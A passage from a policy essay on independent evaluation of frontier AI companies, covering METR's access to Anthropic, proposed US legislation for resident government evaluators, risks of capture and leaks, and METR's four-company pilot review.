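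When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to let evaluators in, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges correctly objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR has only the access Anthropic allows, which Anthropic can withdraw. A fixed term, with a public explanation if the company ends it early, would discourage Anthropic from withdrawing access, but only a law could prevent it.

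Several politicians have proposed such laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which has passed. All three would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which may be months after the company starts using it internally. Amodei's November plan for legislation also includes evaluators inside the companies.

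Government evaluators would not need a company's goodwill or money, and Britain's AI Security Institute has shown by testing Mythos Preview that a public body can run demanding tests. But government evaluators would depend on politicians, who may want a frightening or comforting verdict, and they might be unable to publish much. METR can tell the public what it thinks but cannot force Anthropic to do anything. An official might be able to stop a dangerous project without explaining why. A law could give resident evaluators the power to demand documents and a duty to publish their conclusions, including disagreements among themselves.

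Any of these arrangements risks capture, because evaluators who spend years beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before joining the company would help, but experts are scarce. When the WHO's secret advisers from 2009 were reviewed, almost half the reviewers came from the same roster as the advisers.

Companies object to outside reviewers mainly because they fear leaks, especially if the reviewers also work with their rivals. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, limits the most sensitive details to the researchers directly involved and has them refer to unreleased models by codename. So many employees already know a company's secrets that six more people add little risk. The risk is greater if the same evaluator knows the secrets of several companies, but that evaluator could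 also notice when one company's safeguards fall behind the others'. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which it examined all four together and none of them could veto the result. METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.
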